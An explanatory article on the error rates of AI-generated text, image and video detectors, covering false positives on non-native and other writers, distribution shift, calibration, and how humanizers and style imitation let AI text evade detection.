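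That is why independent tests can't yet confirm the rates that Pangram advertises. Jabarian and Imas tried capping the false positive rate at one in 10,000, but their corpus was too small to measure a rate that low, and Pangram still falsely flagged one of 1,992 texts at that setting. At a threshold of 0.5 it made no false flags, which is compatible with a true rate as high as about one in 660. Adding the 495 passages from Epoch AI's test, where Pangram also made no false accusations, lowers that limit only to about one in 800.

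Only the vendor has published larger-scale figures. Pangram reports a false positive rate of 0.0041% for Pangram 4, or about one in 24,000, from a test on a million samples of English web text, according to eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review*. The company gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.0032% to 0.0050%, which accounts for chance variation in the sample but not for any differences between student writing and web text. *Pangram 4*, a companion article from eesel AI, notes that an FAQ on Pangram's site still gives the rate as one in 10,000.

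Emi, writing for Pangram, cites a Turnitin white paper that puts Turnitin's false positive rate at 0.51% of academic documents, or about one in 200. Emi compares this with Pangram's 0.004% on "a similar dataset", but the comparison is only approximate because Pangram did not run Turnitin's software on its own essays. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) notes that Turnitin also reports a rate of up to 4% for individual sentences. At that rate, the software could highlight as many as four sentences in a human-written essay of 100, where an instructor looking for suspicious sentences would see them.

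### Rates from 0.05% to 68.6%

*Watching the detectors*, a University of Florida study presented at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, reached a much harsher conclusion. Seth Layton and colleagues gathered about 6,000 papers submitted to leading computer security conferences before ChatGPT existed, had language models write clones of them, and ran five popular commercial detectors on both sets. The detectors' false positive rates ranged from 0.05% to 68.6%. Across 6,000 human papers, those rates would mean from about three false accusations to more than 4,000.

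The researchers called the tools "poorly suited for deployment in academic or high-stakes contexts", whereas Jabarian and Imas found one that they considered fit for a strict policy. Both conclusions can be right, because two of the five detectors in the Florida study performed well, and the lowest false positive rate in that study is in the range that Jabarian and Imas measured for the best tools. The disagreement is mainly about what to conclude from the differences between detectors. Anyone judging commercial detectors as a class has to count the bad ones, since schools and publishers buy those too, but someone choosing a single product can ignore them.

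An honest author's risk of being falsely flagged varied more than a thousandfold depending on the software, which the author usually doesn't choose. Detectors differ too much for either "AI detectors are accurate" or "AI detectors don't work" to be a good summary. An institution that cites research on detectors to defend a decision should be able to show that the research tested the product it used.

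Layton and colleagues also based their conclusion on how easily AI text evaded the detectors after being reworded, a weakness that a low false positive rate doesn't fix. They were specifically considering the use of detectors to estimate how much of the scientific literature is AI-written. A detector with a false positive rate at the high end of their range would have labeled most security papers published before ChatGPT's release as AI-written.

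A low false positive rate isn't enough to identify a good detector either, as Content at Scale had shown in 2023. The detectors in the Florida study missed between 0.3% and 99.6% of AI text. *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (Tufts and Zhao, 2025) found that detectors held to a 1% false positive rate could catch as little as 0% of AI text in some settings. A buyer needs both the false positive rate and the miss rate, measured at the same threshold on the same kind of writing.

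### Writers working in a second language

The TOEFL result may have had more than one cause, because the writers differed from American eighth-graders in age and task as well as in language. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a paper on detecting machine-generated Russian, notes that researchers usually check for unfairness by attributes of the writer, such as native language or dialect. Part of the gap may come instead from the conditions under which a group usually writes. If tightly regimented writing looks more machine-like, a group tested only on exam essays will look machine-like too. Someone flagged on an exam would still be wrongly accused, but the same person's blog posts might pass.

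In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) avoided the problem by comparing each document before and after editing. They obtained 135,389 documents by non-native English writers, mostly academic manuscripts and application essays, each revised by a native speaker at a professional editing service between 2018 and 2025. The service's rules banned AI rewriting. The two versions therefore had the same author, topic and argument, and differed only in their English. They ran 13 publicly available detectors on both versions. The table shows false positive rates for seven of the detectors on the documents from 2018 to 2022.

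| Detector | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| BiScope | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The highest rates reflect the setup more than what a careful user would see. Park and colleagues converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged anything above 0.5, without tuning. Log-rank is a simple measure of how predictable a text's words are, and there is no reason to expect 0.5 to be a sensible cutoff between human and AI text. They put more trust in the changes between versions than in the absolute rates.

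The same editing more than halved a writer's risk of a false flag from MAGE but raised it by about a quarter with Fast-DetectGPT. The paper is somewhat inconsistent about the sizes of these shifts, but not their directions. Since a person wrote both versions, the detectors must have been responding to style. Only seven of the 13 detectors shifted enough to meet conventional standards of practical importance, and the amount of editing explained at most about 4% of the variation in the shifts.

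The study tested no commercial detectors and included no AI-written documents for comparison. One of its three researchers works for Wordvice, an editing company named on the paper alongside the university. Still, the pairs complicate the usual explanation for the bias, that a limited vocabulary makes non-native prose predictable. Correct, idiomatic English is also predictable to a language model. Professional editors made the vocabulary slightly more varied, but the detectors that rely on predictability tended to give the edited versions higher AI scores.

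*Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) argues that even detectors trained on labeled examples mostly measure how typical a text is, much as the simpler perplexity methods do. If so, some human writers are flagged because of the same property that the detector uses to find AI text. According to the paper's impossibility result, neither changing the training nor correcting texts one at a time can remove this bias without also removing what the detector needs to find AI text.

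The best commercial tools may nevertheless have made the problem much smaller, although most of the evidence comes from their makers. Pangram reports no false flags on the TOEFL essays that detectors often misjudged in 2023. GPTZero reports that it flagged 1.1% of them and labeled another 6.6% "Possible AI content". These are large improvements on 61.3%, but any vendor would want to pass such a famous test, and a tool with a true false positive rate of about 3% could still get a perfect score on 91 essays.

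Larger comparisons have found similar results. In Turnitin's own evaluation, as cited by Pangram, Turnitin wrongly flagged 1.4% of documents by non-native writers and 1.3% of those by native writers when the documents had at least 300 words. Pangram reports rates of 0.02% and 0.00% for its own product on the same datasets. Turnitin did find a significant gap between the two groups on shorter texts, which gives instructors who want to treat non-native writers fairly another reason not to run short answers through a detector.

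Independent results are more mixed. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites a 2026 comparison of sixteen systems in which essays by English learners were still labeled machine-written more often. Park and colleagues found that Binoculars wrongly flagged almost none of the non-native documents in their study, but they did not measure how much AI text it would have caught at the same setting. The gap seems to have narrowed greatly in the leading products, but it has not closed across the tools that people actually use, and there is little large-scale independent testing of the leading products on non-native writers.

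### Different fields, and writing from after 2022

All of these false positive rates depend on knowing that a person wrote the text, and the easiest way to be sure is to use writing from before ChatGPT. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* tested detectors on both older and newer writing, using 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, roughly half from 2013 to 2015 and half from 2023 to 2025. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the older abstracts. Pangram flagged 14.9% of the recent ones and GPTZero flagged 8.9%, with large differences between fields.

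| Field, 2023–2025 | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| Computer science | 9.6% | 6.0% |
| Political science | 24.1% | 15.2% |
| Theology | 26.6% | 15.2% |

The paper does not establish that these detectors discriminate against theologians. It does not call the recent flags false positives, because some of the writers may have used AI and nobody recorded who did. It advises readers to expect higher flag rates outside the sciences and reports that scores rise with long words and academic vocabulary. But that correlation comes from a pool that includes AI rewrites as well as originals, so it can't show that such vocabulary gets human writing flagged.

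Neither tool flagged any of the 152 older abstracts from theology and political science, although scholars in these fields presumably wrote in an academic style in 2014 too. If that style were enough to explain a flag rate of about 25%, the tools would have flagged dozens of the older abstracts.

A rough calculation also favors AI use as the main explanation. When the researchers had a Gemini model polish the older abstracts, Pangram flagged 64.4% of them and GPTZero flagged 37.6%. If every flag on a recent abstract came from this kind of polishing, Pangram's rate of 14.9% would mean that about 23% of authors had used it, and GPTZero's 8.9% would mean about 24%. The two tools differ greatly in sensitivity, so such similar estimates are what one would expect if both were detecting real AI editing. The calculation isn't proof, since real authors use other models and instructions, and it can't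 show that any particular theologian used AI.

Human writing may also have changed. People who read a lot of AI prose could be picking up its habits, and if so, false positive rates measured on old text would understate the rate for today's students. Testers know that people wrote the old text, but they can't be sure of that with new text found online. They could collect new writing under supervision, but that would take far more work than downloading old abstracts.

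The same uncertainty affects comparisons between groups of writers. In *Response to "ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection"*, Shue, Jairath and Hu (2025) report that, in their study of letters to a dermatology journal, detectors were more likely to flag letters from three Asian countries in 2024 than in 2020. When the researchers had AI polish the letters for readability, detectors flagged 75% to 85% of them, whatever the year or the writers' language background. Du and Koga (2025), commenting on the study in *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*, say the detectors had classified 97% to 100% of the letters as human before polishing. They also object that the study used US affiliation to identify native speakers, which is a poor guide to a writer's first language.

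The rise between 2020 and 2024 probably happened because non-native authors began using AI to improve their English. Even a perfectly accurate detector would have flagged these authors more often.

### Neurodivergent writers and other groups

Autistic students and academics have reported false accusations that they attribute to a formal or formulaic style. There is little sound evidence on whether detectors flag their writing more often. In *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) say that nobody had formally investigated the question before them. They ran a detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts, some from forums for autistic people and some from general forums with similar personal stories. The detector flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others.

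The difference is statistically significant but amounts to four posts in a thousand. It persisted when the researchers cut every post to 300 words, with rates of 1.7% and 1.2%. Chambers and Kelley suspect that the true gap is larger, because some people who post in autism forums are not autistic and some who post in general forums are. That is plausible, but the two sets of posts also differed in topic, and some of the newer posts could have been AI-written. The posts from the autism forums did not have lower perplexity, which would have been the most obvious explanation for a bias.

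The choice of detector is a bigger weakness. Chambers and Kelley used OpenAI's 2019 tool for recognizing text from GPT-2, which schools have little reason to use now. It flagged 1.7% of their posts overall, but a version of it, the open-source detector in Jabarian and Imas's study, flagged 95% of human passages at the same threshold of 0.5. A difference that large suggests the testers set up the software differently, perhaps by reading opposite outputs as the AI score. Chambers and Kelley's study provides almost no evidence about how often Pangram, GPTZero or Turnitin flags autistic writers, and none about people with dyslexia or ADHD.

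Research on detector bias against other groups is also sparse, according to *BAID* (2025), a benchmark that tests for bias across demographics, age, school grade, dialect, formality, political leaning and topic. Chambers and Kelley also cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said that someone had falsely accused them of using AI for an assignment. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers. The survey relied on teenagers' own reports, and teachers can accuse students without using a detector, so the disparity may come from whom teachers suspect or whose work they choose to check.

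## Why detectors fail on material unlike their training data

A detector learns which signs separate human from AI work in a particular set of examples, and those signs may not separate them elsewhere. Distribution shift is a difference between the material developers used to train or test a detector and the material people later run through it. It helps explain why one product can have a false positive rate of zero on novels and a higher one on recipes or short reviews. It is also a main reason that image and video detectors with nearly perfect published scores do badly on material from social media.

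### What can change

A detector can fail when the subject or genre of a text is new to it. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, trained a detector on student theses and paper abstracts to classify text as human, AI-made or mixed. It classified 93.7% of new texts of the same kind correctly, but only 72.7% of essays for IELTS, an English exam. Text from a new AI model can also cause errors, but in this study it made little difference on academic text, where accuracy was 92.7% for three models absent from the training data. When both the genre and the models were new, accuracy fell to 67.7%.

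It is hard to predict which genres a detector will misjudge. *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026) compares detectors built on two standard language networks, BERT and RoBERTa, and trained on the same collection of human and ChatGPT answers to questions. The researchers set each detector's threshold once, on text from that collection, and kept it fixed, as a school with no labeled examples of its own would have to. On new answers from the collection, the detectors averaged 98.3% and 99.5% accuracy across human and AI text. The table shows how often they wrongly flagged human writing from other sources.

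| Source of human writing | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 9.9% | 51.6% |
| wikiHow | 6.6% | 49.2% |
| Reddit | 0.9% | 46.1% |
| Scientific papers | 41.5% | 0.0% |
| Peer reviews | 0.0% | 0.7% |

RoBERTa flagged half of the Wikipedia text as AI-made and none of the scientific papers, while BERT did worst on the papers. The two networks apparently learned to rely on different signs from the same examples, so they failed on different kinds of text.

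The base rate, meaning the share of texts that are AI-made, can also change. This changes the chance that a text with a given score is AI-made, even if human and AI writing stay the same.

Finally, social media platforms shrink and recompress uploads, which removes fine detail that many image detectors rely on. Compression can also cause problems in training. If the real photos in a training set are heavily compressed and the fakes are not, a detector can get a high score just by recognizing compression. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) notes that researchers found such shortcuts, based on compression and resolution, in GenImage, a benchmark with millions of images.

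### Confident errors on unfamiliar text

Shen and colleagues studied the effect of a new genre more closely with MAGE, a collection of human and AI text from ten sources, including Yelp reviews, news and scientific writing. They trained a version of RoBERTa on nine of the sources and tested it on the tenth, repeating this until they had tested every source. The same kind of detector had matched or beaten several specially designed ones on familiar text.

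Over the ten rounds, the detector judged 5,000 human and 5,000 AI texts. It gave 3,019 of the human texts, or 60.4%, at least a 0.95 probability of being AI-written. Of all the texts, 99.4% scored either at most 0.05 or at least 0.95, and the detector was right on only 69% of those. Nearly all of its confident errors were human texts that it labeled AI-made.

Yet its AUROC averaged 0.934 over the ten rounds, which would normally suggest a good detector. The two results are compatible because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose every human text from a new source scores 0.97 and every AI text scores 0.99. The AUROC is a perfect 1 because every AI text ranks above every human one, but a threshold of 0.95 flags all the human texts too. In the experiment, the shift was less extreme. Many human texts moved up into the range where AI texts score but mostly still ranked below them,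 so the AUROC stayed high even though the old threshold no longer separated the two groups.

A new threshold would have reduced false positives on unfamiliar sources, but the detector would still have caught less AI text there than on familiar material. At an FPR of 1%, it caught 80.1% of AI text on familiar material, an average of 58.8% on unfamiliar sources, and only 27.4% on the worst one. Those figures are optimistic for an ordinary user, who would need human texts from the new source to find the right threshold. Someone who kept the old threshold would have flagged most of the human writers.

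A detector can perform even worse despite a high AUROC. Another detector that Shen and colleagues trained, on a collection called MIRAGE, had an AUROC of 0.92 on unfamiliar academic text but caught just 4.2% of the AI text at an FPR of 1%. A detector trained on MAGE, however, caught 89.6% of the AI text at the same FPR on a separate collection of ChatGPT's answers to questions. Unfamiliar text does not always seriously reduce a detector's performance, but its score on familiar text does little to predict when that will happen.

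These error rates don't apply to Pangram or GPTZero, whose developers presumably train on far more varied text. Jabarian and Imas found few false positives from either product across six genres. But more variety may not fully solve the problem. When Shen and colleagues trained detectors on several collections at once, the detectors still performed far worse on the collection left out than on familiar text. Customers also can't check whether a vendor's training data included anything like their own students' lab reports.

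### Calibration error and the base-rate correction

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a detector's confidence is from its accuracy. To calculate it, a tester sorts the verdicts into groups by confidence and finds the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

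Here n_b is the number of verdicts in group b, and N is the total. A common variant compares the average score in each group with the share of texts that are AI-made. *SnapJudge* (2026), a paper on detecting AI text in mathematical writing, uses it with eight groups. In the group with the lowest scores, a detector used for comparison gave an average score of 0.001, but 3.2% of the texts were AI-made, a gap of about three percentage points.

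The detector in the MAGE experiment was much more poorly calibrated. It gave 99.4% of its verdicts with at least 95% confidence, but only 69% of those were right, so its confidence exceeded its accuracy by at least 26 points in that group. Because the group contains almost every verdict, the expected calibration error (ECE) is also at least about 26 points.

Overall accuracy was 69%, but the errors were lopsided. The published figures imply that a score of 0.05 or less was nearly always right, while a score of 0.95 or more was right only about 62% of the time. A writer who received a high score was therefore more likely to be misjudged than the overall accuracy suggests.

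Half of the texts in that test were AI-made, which is more than most teachers would expect in a class. Even a well-calibrated score is too high, as explained earlier, where AI text is rarer than it was in the calibration data. The general correction works in odds:

corrected odds = score ÷ (1 − score) × (new base-rate odds ÷ old base-rate odds)

If half the texts in the calibration data were AI-made, but only one in ten is AI-made where the detector is now used, a score of 0.95 gives corrected odds of 19 to 9, or a 68% chance that the text is AI-made. The score would have to be about 0.994 for that chance to reach 95%.

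This correction assumes that only the proportions of human and AI texts have changed since calibration, and that the texts themselves still look the same. If the genre has also changed, scores can be much less reliable. With the error rates from the MAGE experiment and a class in which one text in ten is AI-made, a score of 0.95 or more would be right only about 15% of the time.

Even a much smaller shift matters. If an unfamiliar genre raised the FPR from 1% to 10% in the earlier example of 10,000 essays, there would be as many false flags as correct ones, and precision would fall from 90.9% to 50%.

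*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) gives a limit on how far a detector's average false alarm rate on new material can exceed its guaranteed rate. The limit is the total variation distance between the old human writing and the new, so a distance of 0.09 would be enough to allow a rise from 1% to 10%. The rise might not happen, since the writing may have changed in ways that the detector ignores. But an institution that doesn't know the distance can't use the formula to rule out the rise.

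### Photos and videos from social media

Image and video detectors also tend to do worse outside the laboratory. On Deepfake-Eval-2024, a benchmark of material that circulated on social media in 2024, open-source detectors lost about half of their AUROC, according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, and no commercial tool reached 90% accuracy. An open-source detector that had scored close to 1 on laboratory data would do little better than chance after such a drop.

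The image part of the benchmark contains 759 real and 1,191 fake images, labeled by forensic analysts. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) report in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* that the best commercial tool classified about 82% of them correctly. Calling every image fake would have scored 61%. Three open-source detectors scored 61% to 69%, even after further training on images from the benchmark.

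Castaneda and colleagues showed that some of this weakness came from poor tuning. One of the open-source detectors adds a simple classifier to a general-purpose vision network. When they adjusted the training settings for this approach, accuracy rose from 63% to 81%, nearly as high as the best commercial tool's. At a strict threshold, their best version caught more than 30% of the fakes without flagging any real image in the test. But they trained and tested it on different parts of the same collection, so the test images were much more like its training data than next year's fakes would be.

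The strongest commercial tools have also produced better results since then. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, September 2025) tested commercial detectors on 232 political images and 173 political videos, most of them from US politics. Professional annotators and experts on political deepfakes had checked whether each was real. Four of the nine commercial image detectors had an AUROC between 0.94 and 0.96, whereas the best of the 15 academic and government detectors reached 0.75. The other five commercial detectors ranged from 0.39 to 0.86, so buying a detector did not guarantee good performance.

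The video tools did considerably worse. The table compares two products that accepted both kinds of file.

| Tool and material | AUROC | Fakes passed as real | Real items flagged as fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI or Not, images | 0.95 | 24 of 200 | 1 of 32 |
| AI or Not, videos | 0.59 | 24 of 141 | 19 of 32 |
| Hive, images | 0.94 | 37 of 200 | 1 of 32 |
| Hive, videos | 0.78 | 93 of 141 | 3 of 32 |

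The counts in the table follow from the accuracy and error rates that Lin and colleagues published. They list only 18 real images and 27 real videos in their data, but their results only add up with 32 of each. They also attribute Hive's high error rate on videos to real footage flagged as fake, but the totals show that the errors were fakes it missed.

The false positive rates are rough because there were so few real items, but AI or Not wrongly flagged one of 32 real images and 19 of 32 real videos, a difference too large to be chance. A journalist who had learned to trust the product on photographs would have had no reason to expect this. Calling every video fake would have been right 81.5% of the time, more often than any of the three commercial video tools.

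Hive's results on images again show that a detector can be good at ranking fakes above real images but have a badly placed threshold. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 detectors and chatbots on 100 images chosen to be difficult, 79 fake and 21 real. Hive had an AUROC of 0.90 but caught only 30% of the fakes at a threshold of 0.5. TruthScan, another commercial product, had an AUROC of 0.92 and caught 35%. Neither flagged any of the real images.

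These tools made the opposite mistake from the text detector in the MAGE experiment. They mostly avoided flagging real photographs, but they missed most fakes because their scores for unfamiliar fakes were too low. Neural Defend did better overall, with an AUROC of 0.98. It caught almost every fake but wrongly flagged three of the 21 real images. Twenty-one real images are too few to show that any of these products is safe for authentic photographs.

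### Filters, subtitles and compression

Real clips from social media often carry subtitles, watermarks or beauty filters, which laboratory clips mostly lack. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?*, examined these differences with DeepFake-MIX, a benchmark of over 50,000 face clips. It combines footage from five platforms, including TikTok and YouTube, with fakes from 26 generation methods. Eight detectors all did worse on the social media footage than on the benchmarks their developers had used. The accuracy of one, LAA-Net, fell from 99% to 69%.

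Ordinary edits can make detectors less accurate. A detector called NPR was 99.0% accurate on one set of clips, 74.8% accurate after the researchers added subtitles, and 66.2% accurate after they added a watermark. Another detector's false positive rate on authentic faces rose from 21.7% to 30.9% with slight brightening and to 35.0% with heavy brightening. Someone who brightens her face in a genuine video may therefore make a detector more likely to call it fake.

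Pirogov and Artemev (2025) tested six open-source detectors on more than 500,000 face-swapped images in *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*. The best detector's AUROC fell from 0.955 to 0.855 when the researchers compressed the fakes as JPEGs, and to 0.386 when they shrank them to 128 pixels. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector usually rated the shrunken fakes as more authentic than the real photographs. Another detector, MAT, improved from 0.80 to 0.88 after compression. This increase may not reflect better detection, because the researchers compressed only the fakes, and they suggest that MAT treated compression as a sign of fakery. If so, it would also flag real photographs saved as JPEGs.

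Pirogov and Artemev work for Sumsub, a company that sells identity verification, and none of the detectors they tested was a commercial product. They also compared compressed fakes with untouched photographs, which is a harsher test than many real cases, where both have gone through the same platform. Lin and colleagues found that further compression and blurring changed most detectors' AUROC by at most about 10%, probably because the test images had already been through such processing on social media.

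### New generators of video and speech

A detector can catch every fake from one new generator and miss most of the fakes from another. In *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*, Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on top of general-purpose networks that had not been trained to detect fakes. For speech, they trained the classifiers on a collection from 2019 and tested them on English recordings from 84 generators in a much newer collection. The best classifier caught an average of 89% of the fakes. It caught every recording from some generators, but only 52% from Microsoft's VibeVoice 1.5B and 39% from DeepGram. The newer collection contains no real speech, so the test doesn't measure how often the classifier would label real speech as fake.

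They found a similar spread for video. A classifier trained on fakes from a single generator had an average AUROC of 0.885 across 31 generators, close to the 0.898 of the best specialized detector, but its AUROC for individual generators ranged from 0.63 to 1. This is partly because the classifier tends to miss a new generator's output when the general-purpose network represents it as closer to real footage than to the fakes used to train the classifier. An average over many generators is therefore little help in judging one suspicious recording from an unknown source.

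Older training data does not always make a detector worse. In *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks*, Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2025) trained a face-video detector on a 2019 collection and tested it on 14 benchmarks released up to 2025. Its AUROC was between 0.87 and 0.97 on four widely used ones. They also found that academic benchmarks had not become steadily harder over those years.

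Their explanation is that the way developers assemble training data matters. They trained on pairs of a real video and a fake made from it, so that the detector couldn't succeed by recognizing a different person or background. Some newer benchmarks use the same idea for testing. *DF26* (2026), for example, compares 271 real videos of people speaking in public with 2,420 generated clips that match their content. Good results on academic collections are still consistent with poor ones on social media, because the academic clips may lack the filters and subtitles found there. AUROC also doesn't show whether the detector's threshold for calling a video fake would still work.

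Independent comparison of commercial voice detectors is beginning. A public leaderboard run by the company Podonos listed 28 systems in October 2026, 18 of them commercial, according to *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026). That account comes from the vendor ranked first.

### Adapting, checking and retraining a detector

One remedy is to adapt the detector with a few examples from each new source. Shen and colleagues used ten human and ten AI texts per source. At a false positive rate of 1%, their detector's average detection rate rose from 58.8% to 62.5%, and it reached 69.0% when they combined the adapted detector with the original. The combination recovered roughly half of what the detector had lost on unfamiliar text. The adapted version alone did worse on some sources, and using 50 examples of each kind instead of ten made little difference in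 a related test. Fuller retraining helped more. In the exam essay experiment, further training on such essays raised accuracy from 72.7% to 91.5%.

These methods need texts of known origin. A teacher can generate ten AI essays on an assignment in a few minutes, but to get ten that she is sure are human-written, she may have to watch students write them.

If a detector still ranks AI work above human work, correcting its scores may be enough. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026) proposes shifting all of a detector's scores by an amount chosen from a small labeled sample, or from the pattern of the scores if there are no labels. This could help a tool like TruthScan, which ranked images well but used a threshold too high for them. It can't help a detector that has lost that ranking.

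Recalibrating a detector does not make it fairer. *Amplifying, Not Learning* proves that if the overall detection rate stays the same, recalibration leaves each group of human writers with the same false positive rate as before. A school could correct its detector for the average student and still leave a student with an unusual style just as likely to be wrongly flagged.

Institutions can validate a detector locally by running it on their own texts that they know humans wrote and counting how many it flags. Even a few texts can reveal a serious failure, though the test doesn't improve the detector. If the detector wrongly flags half of such texts, as RoBERTa did with Wikipedia, the chance that ten texts all pass is about one in a thousand. If it flags a tenth of them, 30 texts will produce at least one false flag 96% of the time. A small sample can therefore give good reason to reject a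 detector, but trusting one requires showing that its false-flag rate is very low, which takes hundreds of texts or more.

Developers can also keep retraining detectors on recent material, as *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* recommends. Yang and colleagues found that detectors trained on DeepFake-MIX generally did well on social media clips. Adding subtitles, watermarks and similar clutter to the training material improved accuracy by about five points. Unmaintained detectors can become useless. Three from a US government research program that has since ended had AUROCs between 0.30 and 0.57 on the political images.

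Retraining can't remove the limit on accuracy set by the overlap between human and AI writing. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) puts the highest possible average accuracy across the two at (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between them. For a TV of 0.5, the limit is 75%. Each update also changes the detector, so an institution that validated last year's version would need to test the new one.

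### Letting the detector abstain

A detector could also withhold its verdict when its confidence is low, but this helps only if its confidence is low in the cases it gets wrong. In the MAGE experiment, withholding every verdict with a score between 0.05 and 0.95 would have removed about 60 of the 10,000 verdicts and left more than 3,000 confident errors. A detector that is overconfident on unfamiliar material needs another basis for abstaining, such as a separate check on whether the input resembles its training data.

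Some products already have simple rules of this kind. Incode, an identity verification tool, rejects an image if it finds no face or only a very small one. That makes sense for software designed for faces, but it was not enough in the test on political images, where Incode's AUROC was only 0.53 on the images it accepted.

Abstention also makes published accuracy harder to compare, because a tool can score higher by abstaining on difficult cases. Deshmukh and colleagues exclude abstentions and failed calls from their accuracy figures and separately report the share of images each tool classified. A buyer needs both numbers and a plan for the cases on which the tool abstains.

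## How evasion and tampering change the errors

Some people alter AI text so that a detector will classify it as human. The detector then misses more AI text, and honest writers make up a larger share of the people it flags. Making some of the same changes to human writing can cause a detector to flag it as AI.

### AI text in a particular author's style

Tufts, Zhao and Li found that prompting alone can defeat older research detectors. Epoch AI tested whether this still works on three commercial detectors, using passages of about 500 words. The 495 human passages came from 99 well-known authors, divided equally among bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. For each author, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote one passage in that author's style and another on the same topic from a plain request. This produced 297 AI passages of each kind.

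| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged, of 495 | 0 | 0 | 19 (4%) |
| Plain AI passages missed, of 297 | 0 | 2 (1%) | 1 (0.3%) |
| Imitations missed, of 297 | 30 (10%) | 32 (11%) | 53 (18%) |
| Fiction imitations missed, of 99 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Blog imitations missed, of 99 | 4 | 6 | 19 |
| Scientific imitations missed, of 99 | 25 | 24 | 29 |

All three detectors caught nearly all the plain AI text, but each missed about a quarter or more of the scientific imitations. Pangram missed 16 of the 33 that Gemini wrote, although with so few passages the true rate could be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds.

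Originality.ai wrongly flagged 16 of 165 human fiction passages and only one of 165 scientific ones, but it missed far more imitations in science than in fiction. It would make these errors if it gave fiction higher scores regardless of who wrote it, because a single threshold would then be too low for fiction and too high for science.

About 12 of Pangram's 30 misses and 6 of GPTZero's 32 were "Mixed" verdicts. An instructor using either detector for screening might have followed those up. Epoch AI ran the test before Pangram 4 came out and did not try manual editing or software that rewrites text.

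### Humanizers

A humanizer is software that rewrites AI text so that detectors pass it as human. In *DAMAGE*, Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025) examined 19 humanizers and paraphrasing tools for their employer, Pangram. The best tools kept the tone and vocabulary of the original, while the worst inserted invented citations, rows of question marks and unreadable sentences. The researchers also had GPT-4o judge whether the original or the rewrite was more fluent. It chose the rewrite 26% of the time for the best group of tools and less than 3% of the time for the worst.

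Rewriting helped AI text evade the detectors of the time. GPTZero's detection rate on AI essays fell from 95.6% to 34.5%, and that of Binoculars, an open research detector, fell from 94.4% to 29.7%. Rewriting also removed watermarks. At a false positive rate of 5%, the test for Google's SynthID watermark detected 87.6% of watermarked texts before paraphrasing and 5.4% afterward.

Newer detectors can fail just as badly. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* tested one commercial humanizer on abstracts that Gemini had rewritten or generated. For papers from 2023 to 2025, the humanizer raised Pangram 3.2's miss rate from 13.5% to 96.6% and GPTZero's from 38.4% to 96.1%. Without the humanizer, Pangram flagged 80.1% of the recent abstracts that Gemini had only polished, and GPTZero flagged 48.5%. Both detectors were therefore far more likely to flag a scholar's own abstract after AI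 polishing than an AI-written abstract that had been humanized. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the polishing went beyond correcting grammar, and the researchers didn't check whether the humanized abstracts were still accurate.

*Humanized but Still True?* (2026) examined whether 11 commercial humanizers changed or removed numbers, dates, names and quotations. Each tool altered or dropped at least one of these details in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. An instructor who checks a quotation against its source may therefore find a problem that the detector missed, although honest students misquote too.

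Rewriting can also backfire. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), light paraphrasing by a small language model made ChatGPT's text easier to detect, apparently because the second model added its own patterns. But heavier rewriting cut the detection rate of the most vulnerable detector from 99.5% to 67.5%.

In an audit of Pangram, Indicator, a publication about digital deception, found a weakness in preliminary tests and built a set of 588 texts to target it. Pangram labeled AI text in this set as human 86% of the time. Because the set targeted a known weakness, that figure would greatly overstate the error rate on ordinary AI text. The auditor was still "relatively impressed" with Pangram's performance, and worried more about people treating its verdicts as "oracular".

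### Who is left among the flagged

Evasion makes a flag weaker evidence even against people who have never used a humanizer. The earlier example had 10,000 essays, 1,000 of them AI-made, a 90% detection rate and a 1% FPR. Suppose two-thirds of the students who used AI disguise their essays well enough to always escape detection. The detector catches 90% of the rest, so its overall detection rate falls to 30%. It makes 300 correct flags instead of 900, but it still flags 90 honest students.

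When some AI users evade the detector, its precision falls from 90.9% to 76.9%. The honest share of flagged students rises from about one in 11 to nearly one in four, although the detector flags honest students at the same rate as before. This is a selection effect, because the flagged group now contains fewer AI users.

| Detection rate | Correct flags | Precision at 1% FPR | Precision at 1 in 10,000 FPR |
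|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 900 | 90.9% | 99.9% |
| 30% | 300 | 76.9% | 99.7% |
| 3.4% | 34 | 27.4% | 97.4% |

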